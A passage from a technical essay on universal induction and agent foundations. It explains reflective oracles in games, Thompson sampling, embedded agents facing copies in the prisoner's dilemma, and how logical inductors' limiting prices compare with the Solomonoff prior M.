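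The strategies that programs with a shared reflective oracle can compute form a much larger solution. They include every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian players who consider all of these strategies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed the proof for players who know the game. In a repeated game, the play of such players approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing strategy alone.

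If the players don't know the game, they may predict well and still play badly. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies keeps repeating heads, heads, tails while the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could win them all. But both players' priors assign a high probability to disaster if they deviate, so neither tries another strategy. Players can avoid this by Thompson sampling, which means repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues show that the probability that such a player's strategy is close to the best response approaches one.

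*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent considers hypotheses about a whole universe that includes the agent. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, its own choice is evidence about the copy's choice, so cooperating can have the higher expected payoff. The paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that these agents' beliefs about one another can all be correct at once.

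### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical inductors handle uncertainty about mathematics, which the standard rules of probability don't allow. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a mathematical claim as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. A program publishes new prices every day, while a slower process proves theorems from fixed axioms.

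The traders are programs that run in polynomial time and choose what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some limit but its possible gains do not. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far allow. The prices form a logical inductor if none of these traders exploits them. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a program whose prices meet this condition.

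Suppose, for example, that the axioms neither prove nor refute a claim, and its price falls towards zero. A trader could spend 50 cents on shares once the price fell below 50 cents, another 25 cents once it fell below 25, and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar, but if the claim were true, its shares would eventually be worth more than any fixed amount. The price therefore can't approach zero.

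Every price settles in the long run, and the limiting prices form a coherent prior, P∞. To use it for ordinary prediction, we add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, one for each bit of the data, with no axioms about them. P∞(x) is then the limiting price of the claim that the bits begin with x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove two theorems about this prior:

- For some positive constant C, P∞(x) is greater than C × M(x) for every finite string x.
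- For every positive constant C, there is a finite string x for which P∞(x) is greater than C × M(x).

The first theorem means that P∞ dominates M, and the second that M does not dominate P∞. The proof of the first uses a trader that follows a rising approximation of M and buys shares in any string priced far below that approximation. The trader spends at most a dollar. If the market underpriced strings by ever larger factors, the trader's average payout under M would exceed any limit, so for any limit, some sequence would have to pay at least that much.

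The second theorem holds for any prior that dominates M and loses no probability, so it is less remarkable than it sounds. After certain strings, M gives almost all its probability to the sequence having ended, while a prior that loses no probability must give at least half to one of the two possible next bits. Normalised M and the reflective predictor therefore also satisfy both theorems.

In their proof, Garrabrant and colleagues number all the programs and consider sequences in which bit n must be 0 if program n halts with output 0, and 1 if it halts with output 1. Otherwise the bit can be either 0 or 1. No program can print a sequence that meets all these requirements, because we could then write another program that looked up its own bit and output the opposite.

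M gives the set of all such sequences zero probability. If it gave the set a positive probability, a program could compute one of the sequences by following the majority of M's weight at each position, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ gives a positive probability to the joint truth of any list of sentences that a program can generate and that is consistent with the axioms. The requirements can be written as such a list. As the strings get longer, the total probability M gives to those that meet the requirements shrinks to zero, while the total P∞ gives them stays above a fixed positive number. So for any given factor, P∞'s probability for some of these strings exceeds M's by more than that factor. This doesn't show that P∞ predicts any particular sequence in the set well.

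The same result applies to the aliens' box. We can list the sentences "the box's nth answer is 'halts' if and only if program n halts" for every n. If the axioms are consistent, P∞ gives the whole list a positive probability. This comes close to what Demski asked for, a prior that explicitly recognises a halting oracle. However, some programs run forever although the axioms can't prove it, and P∞ gives each of them some probability of halting. An inductor that became sure the box was right would still be unsure what the box would answer for those programs.

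P∞ is limit computable, so H is enough to construct a sequence that it never learns to predict, just as for the reflective predictor.

### What an ordinary computer can obtain

Leike and colleagues describe a program that approximates a reflective oracle. At stage k, it proposes rounded answers to the first k queries, runs the machines in those queries for k steps, and checks that the answers are consistent with the results. If no consistent extension exists, it changes earlier answers. It changes each answer only finitely many times, but no program can always determine whether an answer is final.

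A logical inductor sets definite prices every day, but its defining condition guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. If we change every price on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues built doesn't do this, but they acknowledge that it is impractical and that its known convergence bounds are poor.

If an agent stops either calculation by a computable rule, its forecasts are computable, so it can't gain an unlimited advantage over M. The result of Ebtekar and colleagues implies that even a large finite advantage would require an enormous running time.

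But an agent with an ordinary computer can't use M either, and logical inductors give it a way to handle mathematical uncertainty, which approximations of M weren't designed to do. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) emphasises that a logical inductor's prices outpace the process that proves theorems. For example, if a program's outputs follow a simple pattern, the prices come to reflect it before anyone has run the program on the later inputs. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches ten cents. This is part of the theory of mathematical uncertainty that Dai's betting agent needed, although a logical inductor doesn't choose actions or decide which claims are worth thinking about.

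An agent with a halting box could calculate P∞ to any precision and could imitate the limit computable reflective oracle by flipping suitably biased coins. It would gain little from either, because M^H dominates every limit computable prior, including these two, and M can match M^H up to a constant if it receives the box's answers as inputs in time.
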